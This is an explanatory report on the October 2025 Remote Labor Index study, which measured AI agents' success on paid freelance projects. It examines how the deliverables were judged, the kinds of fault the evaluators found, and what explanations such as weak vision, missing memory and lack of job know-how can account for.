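# Why AI agents failed freelance projects in the October 2025 study: vision, memory and job know-how

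## The study and the explanations its researchers gave

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can complete without human help. An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an image generator. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, and Scale AI, a company that provides data to AI developers, published the test in October 2025. Its 240 projects, which range from floor plans to video games, are jobs that human professionals had already finished. The best of six agents delivered acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

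Researchers on the study gave several explanations for the agents' failures, some in the paper and some to the press. They said that agents have weak visual skills, do not check their work, have no long-term memory, and cannot learn a job by doing it. The study measured how often evaluators rejected an agent's files and what was visibly wrong with them. The researchers inferred the causes, and some of those inferences rely on a second paper, about human-level AI in general, which several of them published in the same month. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 15.8% within eight months of the study. A good explanation also has to account for that rise.

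### The projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) divides every project into three parts. The brief is the client's written description of the work and of the files to hand over. The input files are whatever the worker needs to start, such as photographs, measurements or sound recordings. The human reference is the finished work of the professional who did the job, and evaluators compared each agent's deliverable (the set of files it handed over) with it. The same professional supplied the brief and the input files, which is some evidence that the job could be done with the material provided.

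In one project, a client redesigning an apartment sent a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The worker had to return six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs, each design with at least three rendered views and a 3D source file. The client also wanted plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation for one final layout, and a clean tracing of the original floor plan in a drafting format. The scanned plan was metric, but the furniture plans had to be in feet and inches. Misreading a wall at the start would spoil most of these files. Other projects were far smaller, such as one that Manus, an agent from a Chinese startup, completed successfully. It asked for two Halloween advertisements on Facebook that combined the client's food photographs with a slogan, a discount and a coupon code.

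Most of the projects came from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The researchers recruited 358 people there, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way, added a few dozen from elsewhere online, and cut the pool through several rounds of review. The final 240 fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video and animation, 3D modelling, architecture, audio production, graphic design, game development and data analysis.

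By the professionals' own account, a project took 28.9 hours on average and 11.5 hours at the median. Some very long jobs, of up to 450 hours, account for the gap between the two figures. Prices show the same skew: $632.60 on average, $200 at the median. All the projects together were worth $143,991. (Times are missing for 16% of the projects and prices for 5%.)

The 2.5% rate depends on which projects the researchers selected. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require physical presence, conversation with the client, teamwork or a long wait before anyone can judge the result. They also left out content writing, reasoning that AI could already do many such projects and that they would provide little information. The rate would almost certainly have been higher with writing jobs included. It would probably have been lower with jobs that involve client contact or teamwork, since an agent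 that does well alone may still do badly with people. The rate therefore describes this collection of projects, not freelance work as a whole.

### The agents and their results

An agent's performance depends on both its model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions, time and a budget. Manus and ChatGPT agent came with their own scaffolds. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used a scaffold with computer use, in which the model operates graphical programs through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a command line, with separate tools for generating images, speech and video. The researchers tested GPT-5 both ways. It completed four projects through the command line and two with computer use, and the table shows the better result.

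The agents' standard instructions were to ask no questions and to hand over the files when finished. Sessions in the computer-use scaffold ended after an hour by default, and generating a deliverable cost $2.34 on average. The automation rate in the table is the share of projects in which evaluators judged the agent's deliverable at least as good as the human reference.

| Agent | Developer | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Value of those projects |
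|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2.1% | 5 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 1.3% | 3 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.8% | 2 | $210 |

The project counts follow from the rates. The public leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has them to two decimals, from 2.50% for Manus down to 0.83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these correspond to whole projects out of 240. (The same page gives 230 as the number of scored projects, but no whole number out of 230 comes to 2.50%.)

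If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for Manus's success rate, based on its six successes, is about 1% to 5%. The ranking of the six agents means little because each completed so few projects. Manus completed six and Gemini two. Even if Gemini's two were among Manus's six, two equally good agents would split the other four projects four to none, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. The evidence that success rates were low is much stronger. The six agents together produced 25 acceptable deliverables in 1,440 attempts, so for at least 215 of the 240 projects none of them produced any. Manus's six successful projects were worth about $287 each, less than half the average project price.

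The researchers also had evaluators compare the agents' deliverables with one another. They converted these preferences into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, with the human professionals set at 1,000. A 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds that the higher-rated work is preferred. Manus reached 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, both far below the professionals, but newer models generally scored higher than older ones. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign of steady progress that the automation rate was too coarse to show.

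### The causes the researchers named

Mazeika and colleagues devote one paragraph of their paper to causes. They grouped the evaluators' written reasons for rejection, from roughly 400 evaluations, into kinds of fault such as missing files and poor quality. From these they argue that many failures stem from deficits in general cognitive skills, and their main example is that agents could not verify their own work and fix the mistakes. They saw this above all in architecture, game development and web development, where a worker checks the result by looking at it, listening to it or clicking through it. They think the successes fit this explanation because many were in projects that consist mainly of text processing or image creation. The pattern is suggestive, but architecture projects also often require specialised software and exact measurements, and either requirement could produce the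 same split.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and a senior author of the study, put the weight elsewhere when speaking to WIRED in October 2025. Landymore, in *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actual Online Freelance Work*, quotes the remark that agents "don't have long-term memory storage and can't do continual learning from experiences." Hendrycks added that they cannot pick up skills on the job as humans do. The paper offers little support for this. Its authors mention memory as one category of skill in which language models may be strong or weak, but they tie no failed project to it. (Hendrycks also advises xAI, the developer of Grok 4, as Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, points out.)

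In The Washington Post in January 2026, Jason Hausenloy, another author of the study, described many of the failures as rather prosaic and attributed them to two limitations. Agents have no long-term memory, so they cannot learn from earlier mistakes or retain feedback over days and weeks. They also struggle with visual understanding, for example in graphic design or when working out how an object would look if rotated. beSpacific's *Can AI do your job?* quotes his overall verdict that current models are "not close to being able to automate real jobs."

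Researchers at Scale AI talked more about the kind of work than about the agents' mental abilities. In Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work*, from November 2025, Bing Liu, the company's director of research, said agents still had trouble with complex interaction with tools, ambiguous briefs and long tasks. In its own announcement of the index, Scale AI concluded that agents are good at creating things from scratch and bad at complex editing and at following a precise brief with many steps. In its example, a client supplied a picture of a ring and asked for a different cut of diamond, but the agent ignored the picture and generated two new rings that did not match each other.

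These accounts are compatible with those from the Center for AI Safety. An agent may fail to edit a ring because it perceives the original poorly, handles the editing software badly, or loses track of the brief. The rejected images could look the same in each case.

The people who offered these explanations knew the failed deliverables well, so their judgment deserves some weight. But none of them reported an experiment that would separate the causes, such as giving an agent notes from earlier projects and counting its successes again. The role of memory is the hardest to judge because the study never gave an agent feedback on one job before it started the next. The results therefore cannot show whether an agent that remembered its mistakes would have done better.

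### The framework behind the diagnosis

Hendrycks's phrase "long-term memory storage" is a technical term from the second paper of that October. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes current models as "frozen" after training, meaning that using a model doesn't change its weights. During a job, the model can take into account only the text and images in its context window, and these are lost when the session ends unless a program saves them.

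Long-term memory is information that survives from one session or project to the next, and it can be as simple as a file of notes. Continual learning is more demanding, because the model has to make lasting improvements from experience after its release, perhaps through durable changes to its weights. For example, an agent could look up in its notes that a client wants dimensions in feet, but it would need continual learning to get better at floor plans by drawing them.

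*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

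GPT-4 got 0 of the 10 points for visual processing because the authors judged that it could neither perceive nor generate images. GPT-5 got 4: two of the four points for perception, two of the three for generating images and video, and none for visual reasoning or for scanning a complicated picture. A model gets both points for visual reasoning if it exceeds 80% on each of five benchmarks and none otherwise, so a model with some ability can still score zero. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of one of these benchmarks, a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, compared with a human average of 88.9%.

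Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. To test this, the examiner presents something to the model, such as a phone number, a short story or a procedure for cleaning a certain kind of data. After the equivalent of two days or a week of other experiences, the examiner asks the model to recall it in a new session, without external tools such as web search. A model with frozen weights and an empty context window has nowhere to store the answer between sessions. The zero therefore follows almost directly from how these models work, and a model that excelled at everything else would also have scored zero.

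Developers work around this by putting whole codebases or the history of a job into a very large context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that accumulate days or weeks of context. That may well be right, but an agent that attempts a freelance project in a single session may not accumulate that much context.

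Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to remove most of the visual weaknesses, but thought continual learning would need a breakthrough. On that view, automation rates on the RLI should climb as models improve in the usual way if poor vision was the main obstacle, but stay low until someone makes the breakthrough if the main obstacle was the lack of continual learning.

Critics of the framework have focused on how it calculates the total score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights because a system could score nine points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-analyses the same scores using averages that a single zero lowers sharply. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with the criticism, warning that a total of 90%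 could hide a crippling lack of memory. The total hardly matters for the freelance projects, however, because explaining those failures requires linking a weak ability to a particular rejected deliverable, and changing the weights does not establish that link.

The framework also applies only partly to the RLI results. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 is the only model with results in both papers. Manus, the best of the six agents, has no profile. The researchers state that they measure cognitive abilities, not specialised, economically valuable know-how, and that their score does not directly predict automation. The ten abilities therefore exclude job know-how, meaning the unwritten standards, file conventions and working methods that a professional learns by doing a particular kind of job. The memory tests include a taught procedure, so they are partly relevant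 to Hendrycks's remark about picking up skills on the job. The tests do not show how much know-how the agents already had from training, or how many of the 240 projects failed for lack of it.

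## How deliverables were judged and what was wrong with them

The study used human evaluators throughout, whom Mazeika and colleagues describe as trained workers and subject experts. The researchers considered automated grading out of reach because judging a project can require operating complicated software, watching long videos and learning something about the trade. The evaluators' written reasons for rejecting deliverables are the starting point for linking those rejections to weak abilities.

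### One evaluation, step by step

Before they started, the evaluators watched instructional videos and read documents about the procedure. They worked in a web-based viewer that could open most of what freelancers produce, including spreadsheets, sound recordings, 3D models and playable web games. Each agent received a list of the formats the viewer supported, so that it could avoid submitting files the viewer couldn't open.

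The evaluator first reads the brief. In one project, the client asked for "Mega Merge", a casual web game in which the player drops objects into a box and combines identical ones into higher-level objects. The client wanted it to run on phones and desktop computers, stay under 5 MB, display the score and the next object, and play relaxing music. The evaluator then opens the human reference, in this case the freelancer's game, and plays it.

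The reference shows what level of work the original client accepted. Evaluators allowed what the training materials call a "zone of acceptable error". If the freelancer had left a minor flaw or omitted something unimportant, the agent could do the same without penalty. For fewer than 20 projects, the viewer also displayed a note on how to judge that job. For example, some freelancers had added features that the researchers left out of the brief, and evaluators were instructed to ignore them.

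Next, the evaluator opens the agent's files and compares them with the reference, checking individual files until confident of a verdict. Evaluators' training covered common problems in AI work, such as unreadable text inside images, or images made of pixels where the client had asked for vector graphics, which a designer can enlarge without loss. Some faults don't show in the file a client would open first. In an example the Center for AI Safety published in July 2026, GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture should have been made from the agent's 3D model, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was a malformed shape without textures.

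The evaluator then gives the agent's deliverable one of three ratings:

1. It falls short of the reference in meeting the brief, or its quality is significantly lower, and a reasonable client would refuse it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the reference does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the conditions for a 2 and is also better overall than the reference.

Ratings of 2 and 3 both count towards the automation rate. The definitions leave a small gap, because a deliverable can be somewhat worse than the freelancer's and still be good enough for the client. The tolerance for minor flaws covers some of these cases, but an evaluator who has just seen an excellent reference may still set a higher bar than the client would.

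Evaluators had to justify every rating in writing. They had up to 20 minutes for each deliverable and took 11.4 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues explain that evaluations were short for such long projects because the agents' errors were often glaring. Evaluators also had instructions to stop early and fail a deliverable once they found a critical flaw that made it unusable.

The final verdict was a majority vote among three independent evaluators. Some deliverables had only two evaluations, presumably because a third vote cannot change the outcome once two evaluators agree.

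### Why the researchers dropped checklists

In preliminary tests, the researchers tried rubrics, which are lists of requirements that an evaluator ticks off. They found that a deliverable could satisfy the items on the list and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. For "Mega Merge", for example, an evaluator can easily check the file size and the score display, but a checklist can't settle whether an object makes a "satisfying" sound when it drops into the box, as the client wanted. An agent could meet every checkable requirement with a game that nobody would pay for. Evaluators did reject web games that worked but had amateurish graphics.

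The researchers therefore asked evaluators for a single overall judgment, like the one reviewers give on a scientific paper or grant application. This was also quicker, since an evaluator could go straight to the biggest problem.

Rubrics suit other kinds of work better. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the RLI with APEX-Agents, a test that uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. About 90% of those tasks call for a text response, which a language model checks against a list of facts. Brand and Burnham think this is reasonable because the facts are relatively objective, but it would be much less reasonable for an animated advertisement.

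Judging each deliverable by a single overall rating with a written explanation made it harder to diagnose why agents failed. Completed rubrics would have recorded which requirements each agent met, so someone could have checked whether agents failed more often on requirements that depend on reading an image or on those deep in a long brief.

Brand and Burnham also complain that outsiders know little about how evaluators judge work as a paying customer would, rather than by its superficial features. The appendix to the RLI paper describes the evaluators' training and the tolerance for minor flaws, which partly addresses this complaint. But Mazeika and colleagues report no comparison between the evaluators' verdicts and those of actual clients.

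The study's imagined client is also limited to accepting or rejecting each deliverable. A real client who receives a folder without the source file can ask for it, and Brand and Burnham note that people's work often involves extended exchanges of this kind. Some rejected deliverables may have needed only one more message, but the automation rate does not distinguish them from hopeless ones.

### How far to trust the verdicts

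The researchers revised the evaluators' instructions and audited their work until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects. With the final instructions, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a deliverable was acceptable.

The agreement figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because evaluators will agree most of the time under almost any procedure if nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each independently accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The figure therefore cannot show that evaluators recognised the same deliverables as successes.

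Comparing two agents' deliverables was a harder test of whether evaluators shared a standard. Evaluators either picked the better deliverable or called the two equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases. So they broadly agreed on which work was better, even when both deliverables were poor.

The researchers' own rechecks are more informative about the automation rate. They audited every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, which was feasible because there were few. The best agent had only six successes, so two wrong acceptances would have changed its score by a third. To look for wrong rejections, two of the paper's authors drew 50 projects at random, took one agent's deliverable from each, and judged these themselves. They found no case in which the evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work.

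Finding no errors among 50 deliverables does not prove that there were none elsewhere. If a fraction q of all the verdicts were wrong rejections, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 50 would be (1 − q)⁵⁰. The upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)⁵⁰ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If the error rate were above 5.8%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 50 would be less than one in twenty. Mazeika and colleagues report 5.8% as the upper bound, with 95% confidence.

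The 5.8% bound is loose for success rates this low. Evaluators rejected 234 of Manus's 240 deliverables. If 5.8% of those rejections were mistakes, Manus completed about 14 more projects, and its automation rate should have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. Nothing in the recheck suggests that this happened. Even if it did, more than nine in ten of its deliverables would still have failed, so readers looking for causes can assume that nearly all the rejected work was seriously flawed.

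The two authors who did the recheck used the evaluators' standard, so they could catch careless verdicts but not a standard that was too strict. The evaluators also knew which deliverable came from the AI and had just learned what faults to expect from it, so they may have noticed flaws that an unsuspecting client would have missed.

Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluation to become slower and agreement to fall as agents improved. The faults have already become subtler. In the jewellery project, an earlier agent ignored the client's picture of a ring, whereas the Center for AI Safety criticised Claude Fable 5's version for the shape of the prongs that hold the stone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists an automation rate of 41.3%. Two evaluators who guessed at that rate would agree only about half the time, so 94.4% agreement would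 be impressive. Brand and Burnham found no statement of how many people judged each deliverable in the evaluations that followed the original paper.

### Four kinds of fault

From the roughly 400 evaluations that they analysed, the researchers derived four kinds of fault, and they assigned one or more to each deliverable.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic geometric shapes; robotic voice-overs |
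| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video that lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes; missing source files |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Files that are empty, damaged or in an unusable format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes its appearance from one 3D view to the next |

Scale AI presents the same percentages as shares of failed submissions, while the paper presents them as shares of all AI deliverables. About 98% of deliverables failed, so switching between the two changes each figure by less than a percentage point.

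The sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. With six agents, 240 projects and two or three evaluations of each deliverable, the study must have produced between about 2,900 and 4,300 evaluations, so the 400 analysed are roughly a tenth of the total. If those 400 were chosen at random, the margin of error would be about five percentage points for poor quality and about four for corrupted files and inconsistencies. Poor quality would still be the most common fault, but the two rarest could easily swap ranks. The researchers also don't report how often two people would assign the same fault to the same deliverable, and the 94.4% agreement covers only acceptance and rejection.

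The four shares add up to 113.7%, so some deliverables had more than one fault. If every deliverable had at least one, the share with more than one was between about 4.6% (if each of those had all four faults) and 13.7% (if each had exactly two). At least 86% of the deliverables therefore had only one recorded fault.

That seems inconsistent with Scale AI's remark that a single failed project often had several of these problems. Its example is the jewellery project, where it criticised both the quality and the consistency of the images. The most likely explanation is that evaluators could stop at the first critical flaw. For example, an evaluator who found half the files missing would not need to check the colours in the rest.

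Evaluators who stopped early would miss some faults more often than others. They can spot an empty folder at once, but have to compare at least two files to notice an inconsistency. The true rate of inconsistencies may therefore be well above 14.8%. Poor quality is probably undercounted too, because evaluators can't judge the quality of a video that doesn't play.

Even with this undercounting, the shares allow a rough division of the problems evaluators recorded. At most 53.3% of the deliverables had missing or corrupted files, which is the sum of those two categories, so at least 46.7% were faulted only for quality or consistency. By the same arithmetic, at least 39.6% were faulted only for missing or corrupted files. A good explanation of the failures has to account for both large groups. Poor visual taste, for instance, might explain a crude drawing but not an empty file.

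The four categories also have no obvious place for work that is neat and complete but wrong. Mazeika and colleagues mention digital floor plans that did not match the client's sketches, which might count as poor quality or as an inconsistency, depending on who sorts them. Scale AI describes the ignored ring picture as a failure to follow the brief, which is not one of the four categories. "Poor quality" may therefore combine work that looks amateurish with work that looks professional but contains serious errors. A better image generator might help an agent avoid the first problem, but it would not help an agent that had misread the client's measurements.

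### From symptom to cause

All four categories describe problems a client would find in the delivered folder, and each problem could have several causes. In the apartment project, for instance, the client wanted a 3D source file with each bathroom design. If an agent delivered pictures of a bathroom without the source file, an evaluator would mark the deliverable as incomplete, whatever the reason for the omission.

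| Possible cause | What happened | What a record of the session would show |
|---|---|---|
| Memory within the project | The agent lost track of the requirement during a long job | It notes the requirement early on and never returns to it |
| Vision | It could not work out the shape of the room from the photographs | It starts a 3D model, gets the walls wrong and gives up |
| Job know-how | It did not understand what designers mean by a source file | It treats a finished picture as the source file |
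| Tools | It had no suitable software, or could not operate it | Error messages appear when it tries to export the model |
| Time | The session ended too soon | The work breaks off halfway through |
| Checking | It made the file but never looked in the delivery folder | The file is still in a working folder |

These causes need different remedies. More time would help an agent whose session ended too soon, and a written list of requirements might help one that lost track of the brief. Neither would help an agent that could not understand the photographs. Causes can also combine, as when an agent spends most of its session struggling with unfamiliar software and has no time left to check the folder.

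The evaluators judged the finished files, so they could not tell these cases apart. They could report that a source file was missing, but not why. The computer-use scaffold recorded every action and output, which provided better evidence for some of the agents, but the published analysis of faults relies on the evaluators' written justifications.

The causes of the other faults are just as unclear. An agent might deliver a childlike drawing because it cannot see how crude the drawing is, has only basic drawing tools, or does not know what a paying client expects.

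Mazeika and colleagues noticed inconsistencies especially when agents used AI generation tools. A designer who builds one 3D model of a house and renders it from several sides gets views that match. If an agent asks an image generator for each view separately, the generator may produce a slightly different house each time. This explains the mismatch, but not why the agent worked that way. It may have been unable to build the model. It may also have been following instructions, since the command-line agents were told to "absolutely use" the image, speech and video generators wherever a task needed them. Brand and Burnham point out that an agent's results then include the weaknesses of those generators, such as inaccurate text in generated video.

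Successful deliverables are hard to interpret for the same reason. Evaluators accepted several audio jobs, including sound effects for a retro video game, a track with the vocals separated from the accompaniment, and voice-overs joined to intro and outro music. These successes don't show that agents have good hearing, because an agent can separate vocals by running an existing program on the file, without being able to judge the result by ear.

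Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to cognitive deficits, but they did not count how many came from weak vision, poor memory or a lack of job know-how. Their figures for poor quality (45.6%) and incomplete work (35.7%) do not measure weak vision or poor memory.

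## Weak visual skills: reading images and building from them

Many of the 240 projects start with a client's photographs or drawings and require finished files that match them. Poor vision could cause errors at several steps in that work. Identifying the step where an error occurred requires some knowledge of how a language model processes images.

### How a model takes in an image

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces of words that it converts into lists of numbers. An image has to reach the model in a similar form, which usually takes five steps:

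1. Software shrinks the image if it exceeds the model's size limit.
2. The software divides the image into a grid of small squares, called patches.
3. A vision encoder, which is a separate neural network, converts every patch into a list of numbers that reflects its content and its place in the grid.
4. A smaller network translates these lists into the format that the language model uses for text.
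5. The language model processes the image together with the words of the brief and writes an answer, such as a description, a list of coordinates or a program.

Shrinking an image is the most obvious way to lose exact lengths. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its software first fits an image for GPT-5 into a square of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, then shrinks it again if the shorter side still exceeds 768 pixels. A floor plan on A4 paper, scanned at 300 dots per inch, measures 3,508 by 2,480 pixels, and GPT-5 receives it at 1,086 by 768. A handwritten digit 2 mm tall shrinks from 24 pixels to 7. On a plan at a scale of 1:100, a wall 10 cm thick shrinks from 12 pixels to fewer than 4.

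An agent can avoid some of this loss by cropping the scan with a program and looking at one enlarged corner at a time, though it then has to fit the corners together. Newer models need to do this less. GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, receives the same scan at full size by default, as 8,580 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which is about ten times as many pixels as GPT-5 gets.

Cutting the image into patches also splits a long wall on a floor plan into pieces that the model has to recognise as one line. *TopoPerception* (2025), a test of whether models perceive the overall structure of an image, warns that resizing, padding and patching can distort the layout. Models that compress the image further to save computation may discard details.

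Rough positions survive image encoding quite well. In experiments for *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used the numbers inside the vision encoder of Gemma 3, a small Google model, to identify which of three positions a coloured square occupied. It was 100% accurate, even for colour combinations that were not in its training data. Reading a floor plan requires much finer distinctions.

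Information can also get lost at the last step, when the language model turns the vision encoder's output into an answer. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of two dotted surfaces meeting at an angle and asked how steeply the surfaces slanted. The dots were the only clue. The models gave the same few answers, most often 0° or ±45°, largely regardless of the true slant, and their median errors exceeded 40°. Yet numbers inside the vision encoders of four models correlated strongly with the true geometry. Training one small model on labelled examples reduced its average error from 48.3° to 4.7°, although its answers still clustered around certain values.

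Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models may register the angle but fail to put it into words. They used only polka dots and ran their training experiment on a small open model, so the finding may not carry over to GPT-5 working with a floor plan. It still matters for agents that draw by writing programs, because they have to write every length and angle as a number.

The limitations OpenAI lists for its models cover much of what a technical drawing contains. OpenAI warns that the models may misread rotated text, confuse solid with dashed lines, give only approximate counts of objects, and struggle with precise positions, such as those of chess pieces on a board.

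### Perceiving, picturing and producing

"Weak visual skills" can mean weakness in at least three abilities. Perceiving is registering what an image shows, such as where an earbud's stem joins the tip. Picturing is working out what the image leaves out, such as how the same earbud looks from the side. Producing is making a file that contains the right shape. People can have one of these abilities without another. For example, most people recognise a bicycle at once, but few can draw one that would work.

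In Hausenloy's example, an agent must picture an object rotated. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested a simple, two-dimensional version of this in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* They showed a model two images and asked whether rotating the first would give the second. Half the pairs were rotated copies and half showed different things, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One of the models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also tested in the RLI study.

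| Images | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| Sketches of objects | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 75.6% | 76.9% |
| Handwritten English letters and digits | 67.8% | 68.3% |

Both models could name the object in a sketch at least 94% of the time. They had more trouble with its geometry, and did worse as the images offered fewer clues to what they depicted. The last two rows are not strictly comparable with the first two, because the researchers rotated photographs and sketches by quarter turns but characters by 10° to 90°. Nearly all of Gemini's errors on the characters were failures to recognise that two images showed the same character, and it very rarely mistook two different characters for the same one.

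Part of this weakness may lie in how a model uses what it perceives. When Qiu and colleagues gave the models two solved examples before the question, GPT-5.2 recognised 85% of the rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%, with only slightly more false matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve. The tests also used only flat images, whereas many RLI projects require a model to imagine solid objects.

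### The floor plan

One client supplied a hand-drawn floor plan and wanted a digital version. The freelancer returned a professional-looking plan. The best AI version had much less detail and, though it looked plausible, was completely wrong. Mazeika and colleagues include such errors among their representative failures, so this was probably not an isolated case.

A draughtsman first identifies the walls, doors and windows in the sketch and reads the handwriting. The next step is to work out which rooms share a wall and which doors connect them. The draughtsman then gives every wall its coordinates, draws the plan, and compares it with the sketch.

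The AI version looked like a floor plan, so the agent could evidently draw one in the conventional way, but the layout did not match the client's apartment. The error therefore arose somewhere between reading the sketch and setting the coordinates, and the agent did not correct it afterwards.

A floor plan that is wrong throughout suggests that the agent failed to reproduce the arrangement of the rooms. It may have misperceived how they fit together, perceived this correctly but made mistakes when writing the coordinates, or barely used the sketch and drawn a typical apartment. Small measurement errors are an unlikely explanation. They do add up, since a model that gets each reading right 97% of the time will get 30 readings all right only 40% of the time (0.97³⁰). But a plan with a few misread lengths still has the right rooms in the right places.

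The finished plan fits all three possibilities. Researchers could narrow them down by asking the same model to list the rooms in the hand-drawn plan and the doors between them. A correct list would mean that the model perceived the drawing well enough and failed at a later step. They could also give the model a correct list with all the measurements as text, and see whether it could then draw the plan. Mazeika and colleagues report neither test. A failure of perception is the most natural guess, since a hand-drawn plan combines line drawing with handwriting, and Qiu and colleagues found models much weaker on both than on photographs.

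### The earbuds

Another client needed marketing material for a new pair of earbuds and supplied five images. Three showed the earbuds from the back, front and top, one showed the replaceable battery, and one showed the charging case. The client wanted five short clips, along with 3D models of the earbuds and the case. The clips had to show the silicone tips, the stem that swaps out to replace the battery, the case, and the left and right markings.

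A professional would probably build one 3D model and film it five times with a virtual camera, which keeps the earbuds identical in every clip. The shape is the difficult part because none of the three main views is from the side, so the modeller has to work out the profile by matching points across the photographs.

No agent delivered acceptable work. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did build 3D models, but poor ones. They chose a sensible method but went wrong somewhere in carrying it out. They may have perceived the photographs badly, failed to combine the views into one solid object, or understood the object but been unable to build it. The last possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an agent that builds a model in code has to describe it with spheres, cylinders or long lists of points, while an earbud consists mostly of smooth, irregular curves. A person with perfect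 eyesight would also struggle to describe such a shape this way.

Manus delivered no 3D model, so its work was incomplete regardless of the clips. The earbuds also changed appearance from one clip to the next. Separate requests to a generator could explain this, as with the mismatched views of a house, although Mazeika and colleagues do not say how Manus made the clips. If it did use a generator, better perception of the photographs would not have been enough to keep the earbuds consistent.

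Poor vision is therefore a better explanation for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 than for Manus, though confirming it even for those two would take further experiments. If an agent built a good model when given exact measurements instead of photographs, its problem was reading the shape from the images. If adding photographs from the side was enough, its problem was picturing the object. An agent that still failed with exact measurements would have a problem producing the model, whether or not its vision was also poor.

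### Why advertisements and logos were easier

Manus could not keep a pair of earbuds consistent, but it succeeded with the two Halloween advertisements. Evaluators also accepted logos made by agents. Success depended on how much the client's material determined the result.

The brief for the advertisements asked for playful seasonal visuals around the client's photographs and offer, so many different pictures would satisfy it. An image generator fills in whatever a request leaves open with something typical, which is fine for a Halloween sale. It's a mistake for a new product like the client's earbuds, because the generator would substitute ordinary details for the ones that set them apart from other earbuds.

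Evaluators used the freelancer's advertisements to judge how good the work had to be, but an agent's version could look entirely different. In the earbuds project, however, the pictures had to match the client's photographs and each other.

The command-line agents' image generator, OpenAI's gpt-image-1, can edit existing images, but supplying a photograph helps only to a limited extent. OpenAI says the model shrinks an image's shorter side to 512 pixels, although a high-fidelity setting gives it additional image tokens. That is probably enough detail for a recognisable plate of food, but it gives the generator little to work from when drawing the joint between an earbud's stem and its battery.

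Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at an interactive data visualization for a different reason. Mazeika and colleagues describe such projects as requiring only code. The data arrive as numbers, which a program can turn into exact positions and colours without the agent reading an image. Agents could therefore be exact as long as they received the exact values as text.

Writing code did not guarantee a good result. One client wanted a dashboard of data from the World Happiness Report, with a map shaded by each country's score. Some AI versions looked adequate at first glance, but countries were missing data, text overlapped, and legends had the wrong colours or none. Some of these errors become obvious only when someone looks at the finished page, so catching them depends on checking the work. Other failures had nothing to do with vision. In another project, the best AI version of a web game was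 playable, but the agent had ignored the instruction to give it a brewing theme.

### Code instead of visual software

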